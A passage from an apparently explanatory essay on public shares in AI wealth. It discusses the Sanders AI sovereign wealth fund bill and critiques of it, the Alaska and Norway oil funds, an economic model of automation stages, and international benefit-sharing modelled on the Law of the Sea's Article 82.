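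The bill includes some protection against this. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, they could not own shares in AI companies, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. But the president would have to choose them from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker drew up. A party that held all three offices would have a great deal of influence over the fund.

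The Forum also objects that one owner would have directors on the boards of rival companies, which American competition law generally forbids for individuals. An owner of half of every AI company loses money when the companies undercut each other. The bill bans the commission from coordinating rivals, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors had the same instructions. That doubt seems right, and customers could end up paying higher prices.

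Weaker competition has an advantage, though, if companies are racing to build something dangerous. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI development. As in the earlier race model, a public stake in all the competing companies could make them more careful by making winning worth less. But the stake would cover only American companies, so their Chinese competitors would have as much reason to hurry as before.

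Prospect raises nearly the opposite concern, that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies. Norway still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic, despite its environmental ambitions. Prospect suspects that Altman may see 5% of OpenAI as a low price for protection from regulation. Taxes create the same temptation, since a government that relies on taxing AI profits also wants them to grow. Shares probably strengthen the temptation, because a new safety rule could reduce their value on the day the government announced it.

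Others, including analysts quoted by The Center Square, think the bill would drive AI businesses offshore. Sanders anticipated this. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did enough business there. These rules would make it hard for Anthropic or OpenAI to avoid the bill by moving, but they wouldn't stop an engineer from founding a new company in another country.

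### What Alaska and Norway limit

Both sides of this argument cite oil funds. Alaska's constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, now worth more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Politicians can't spend the principal, but since 2018 state law has let them withdraw about 5% of the fund's five-year average value each year.

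The legislature divides that money between public services and a payment to each resident. The spending rule protects the fund from politicians much better than it protects this payment, which was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Five percent of the fund would be more than $5,000 per resident, so the 2025 payment used no more than about a fifth of that amount.

Norway's government puts all its oil revenue into a fund that Prospect values at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return above inflation, which it estimates at 3% a year, though it can spend more in a recession. That 3% comes to about $11,700 per citizen a year. The money pays for public services and is not distributed directly to citizens.

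These rules limit how much the government can take from the fund each year, so that later generations benefit too, but they don't limit what the public is owed. Whatever the government doesn't spend this year stays in the fund and increases what it can spend later. Norwegians are among the richest people in the world and still have a claim to the oil revenue. Under a cutoff, that money would have gone back to the oil companies once Norwegians became comfortable.

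Sanders's fund would adopt Alaska's 5% rule but smooth payments less, because it would average the fund's value over a single year. If the value fell by half and stayed there, his payments would halve within about a year, while Alaska's limit would fall by roughly a tenth of its original level each year for five years. This difference is important for a fund that held only AI shares. Norway invested its oil money in small stakes in thousands of companies worldwide, so a slump in one industry does its fund little harm.

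A spending rule can also hold money back when people need it most. If millions of people lost their jobs in two or three years, a payout fixed at 5% of the fund would save most of the money for their grandchildren, who would probably be richer. A sensible rule for an AI fund would allow larger payments in such an emergency, as Norway does in a recession, with a plan to return to the normal rate.

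Britain shared the North Sea with Norway but, unlike Norway, spent its oil revenue as it arrived. LabourList (2026) uses this contrast to argue for a British fund that would invest the wealth created from public data. Supporters of AI funds sometimes take the comparison too far. Norway's oil exists whether or not anyone invests, whereas AI models exist only because investors paid for them. Taking the whole windfall from a natural resource therefore discourages investment much less than taking half of every AI company.

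### Which claims survive automation

How well a tax or a stake works may depend on how much of the economy AI takes over. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals at three levels of automation. In their framework, output is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

K is physical capital, which includes chips and robots as well as ordinary machines and buildings. H is human thinking, and G combines it with the work of AI software. A lot of physical capital is of little use without more thinking, and vice versa. The scarcer input earns most of the income.

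At the first level, AI is a tool that people use. At the second, it does some essential tasks alone but still needs people for others. In both cases, software becomes so plentiful that human thinking is the bottleneck. Workers keep a substantial share of income, while the share going to AI software shrinks. Inequality rises for a while, then falls back towards its earlier level.

At the third level, AI can do every essential task. Human thinking is no longer scarce, and neither is software, since anyone with enough chips can run more copies. Chips, robots and other physical capital become the bottleneck, and the share of income going to their owners approaches 100%.

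A tax on the use of AI models, like the one Amodei floated, helps at first, but its effect later fades because it falls on software, whose share of income approaches zero at all three levels. Growiec and colleagues find that two policies keep working. One gives everyone a share of the capital itself. The other taxes income from capital and pays out the revenue equally, in payments that rise with that income.

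Suppose that, at the third level, the state owns half of all capital and pays out the income equally. A person who owns nothing else gets half the average income, whether the average is $20,000 or $2 million. Someone whose private capital would have brought in 100 times the average ends up with 50.5 times. A fixed public stake in the whole economy would thus create the kind of rising floor described earlier, without anyone having to revise it. Sanders's fund would fall short of this because it covers only part of the economy and might pay out only part of its income.

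In this framework, a 50% tax on capital income would produce the same incomes as a 50% stake, but Growiec and colleagues suspect that the tax would be less durable. Owners could move capital abroad or hide its value, and would have reason to lobby for payments that grew more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues also want people to be unable to sell their public shares, as with the dividend claims discussed earlier.

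Growiec and colleagues don't forecast when any of this will happen or put figures on it. They also assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, which leaves out most of the effect of monopoly. If two developers continued to sell most of the world's AI, software profits could last much longer than the framework implies. A fund that held stakes in developers, chipmakers and data centres would be safer than one that had to guess which of them would collect the windfall. The Sanders bill does better on this point than Altman's 5% offer or Anthropic's own fund.

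### Most people live somewhere else

Growiec and colleagues also consider a country whose AI systems and machines belong to foreigners, so the income from these assets flows abroad. This can reduce inequality within the country because fewer rich owners live there, but it also leaves the country's people poorer.

The Philippines, for example, has a large call-centre industry. Suppose an American bank pays a company in Manila 100 to answer its customers' calls, then replaces it with an American company's AI system that costs 40. The bank saves 60, the AI company takes in 40, and the Philippines loses 100. Under the Sanders bill, Americans would own half of the AI company, while the Filipino workers who lost their jobs would get nothing.

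This exclusion seems to conflict with the bill's reasoning. Its findings describe AI as the product of "humanity's collective intelligence" and state that the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity", but only about 4% of humanity lives in the United States. Developers also trained their models on text by Filipino and Nigerian writers, so an argument from training data supports paying them too. Byrne's argument from grid connections and planning permission fits a national fund better, because individual countries provide both.

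If Sanders's fund divided its $350 billion equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. If it paid only the 808 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $433, or $1.19 a day.

Countries with no AI company to tax have other ways to seek a share of the gains. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, so a company could not avoid paying by moving its headquarters. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* suggests a surcharge on data centres, a royalty for training on public text and images, and a payment from companies that replace workers with AI. But poor countries have few data centres and buy little AI. If Kenya accounted for 0.1% of an AI company's sales, a sales-based rule would give it a claim on 0.1% of the profit, even if Kenyan workers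 had suffered much greater losses.

### Money, access or computing power

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three ways a country with advanced AI can share its benefits. The country can share the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power, give others access to finished systems, or hand over part of the profits. The paper also discusses reasons to share, including economic development, other countries' wish to control their own technology, and the political goodwill that sharing might earn.

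These reasons favour different methods. A country that wants technological independence needs computing power and skilled people, but sharing those could spread dangerous capabilities. Access to a finished model is easier to control, which also leaves the receiving country dependent on a supplier that can cut it off. Money is the most flexible method and carries the least security risk, but it does not help a country build its own industry.

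Unlike more money, more access to AI stops helping a country after a certain point. Once every clinic has an AI system that can diagnose common diseases, a second copy adds nothing. A promise of access can therefore be completely fulfilled in a way that a promise of income can't, although each new generation of systems would again raise the question of whether countries have enough access.

### The oil beyond 200 miles

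International law already has a rule for sharing profits from a resource that one country controls. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a coastal state may have rights to oil and minerals in its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Some governments had wanted to treat that seabed as humanity's common property. Article 82 was a compromise: coastal states kept the resources but agreed to share some of what they produced there.

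A state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value or volume of that year's production. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, and then stays there. If a site produced $1 billion worth of oil a year for twenty years, the state would pay $840 million in total, or 4.2% of the $20 billion.

The payments go through the International Seabed Authority, which must divide them fairly among the treaty's members, with particular attention to the poorest and landlocked countries. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral doesn't have to pay. Article 82 has a trigger and an upper limit on the rate, but no target or cutoff.

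Drilling so far out was barely practical when governments accepted this rule, so they gave up little by agreeing. Nobody owed anything for decades, so the rule is much better evidence about how to get an agreement than about whether states will keep it. The United States has never ratified the treaty.

The rule would need some changes to work for AI. The five free years let an oil company recover the cost of a well, but an AI model is out of date long before then. If the five years restarted with each model, no company would ever pay, so the period would have to apply to the company as a whole. A charge on production is easier to check than one on profit, but companies that make losses would have to pay it too. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year. Seven percent of that is $7.6 billion, or 92 cents for each person in the world.

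### A percentage or a target abroad

A state that wanted to share its AI gains abroad could promise a fixed percentage or promise to pay until people elsewhere had enough, as under Rawls's duty of assistance. The next table is based on an assumed cost of 100 a year to bring everyone abroad up to the target. In the last column, which combines the two approaches, the state pays 7% of its revenue until it has covered that cost and then 1% of any further revenue.

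| State's yearly AI revenue | Fixed 7% | Whatever the target costs | 7% up to the target, then 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 100 | 35 |
| 1,500 | 105 | 100 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 100 | 186 |

The target protects poor people best when revenue is low, but it would then take a fifth of what the state collects, which few governments would accept. When revenue is high, it would take only 1% of revenue, and people abroad would have enough by today's standards but receive a tiny share of the gains.

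A percentage is easier to enforce than a target standard of living. Auditors can check whether a state has paid 7% of its revenue, but someone has to judge whether every foreign household has reached a decent standard of living. The paying state would gain from declaring success early, and a corrupt government might gain from keeping its people poor enough to qualify. Even a clear percentage achieves little without a penalty for missing it. Most rich countries have never met the United Nations target, set in 1970, of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

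A target fits if the only aim of sharing is to relieve poverty, but it fits badly if people abroad have a claim because AI developers used their work or automated their jobs. Lost jobs and the value of training data both grow with the AI industry, so a percentage tracks them fairly well.

A rule that pays everyone equally would have China paying the United States or the reverse, so states will object to it if they fear their rivals. States can avoid this problem by fixing the total as a percentage and distributing it according to need, as Article 82 does. Rich rivals then get little or nothing, and a state that pays loses little relative strength. If extreme poverty disappeared, the same money could go to people on slightly higher incomes, and states would not have to renegotiate how much they owed.

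For Sanders's fund, a 7% share would come to $24.5 billion in the first year. That would reduce each American's $1,030 by about $72 and give each of the world's 808 million poorest people about $30. If the share started at 1% and rose over several years, as it does under Article 82, the early cost would be about $10 per American.
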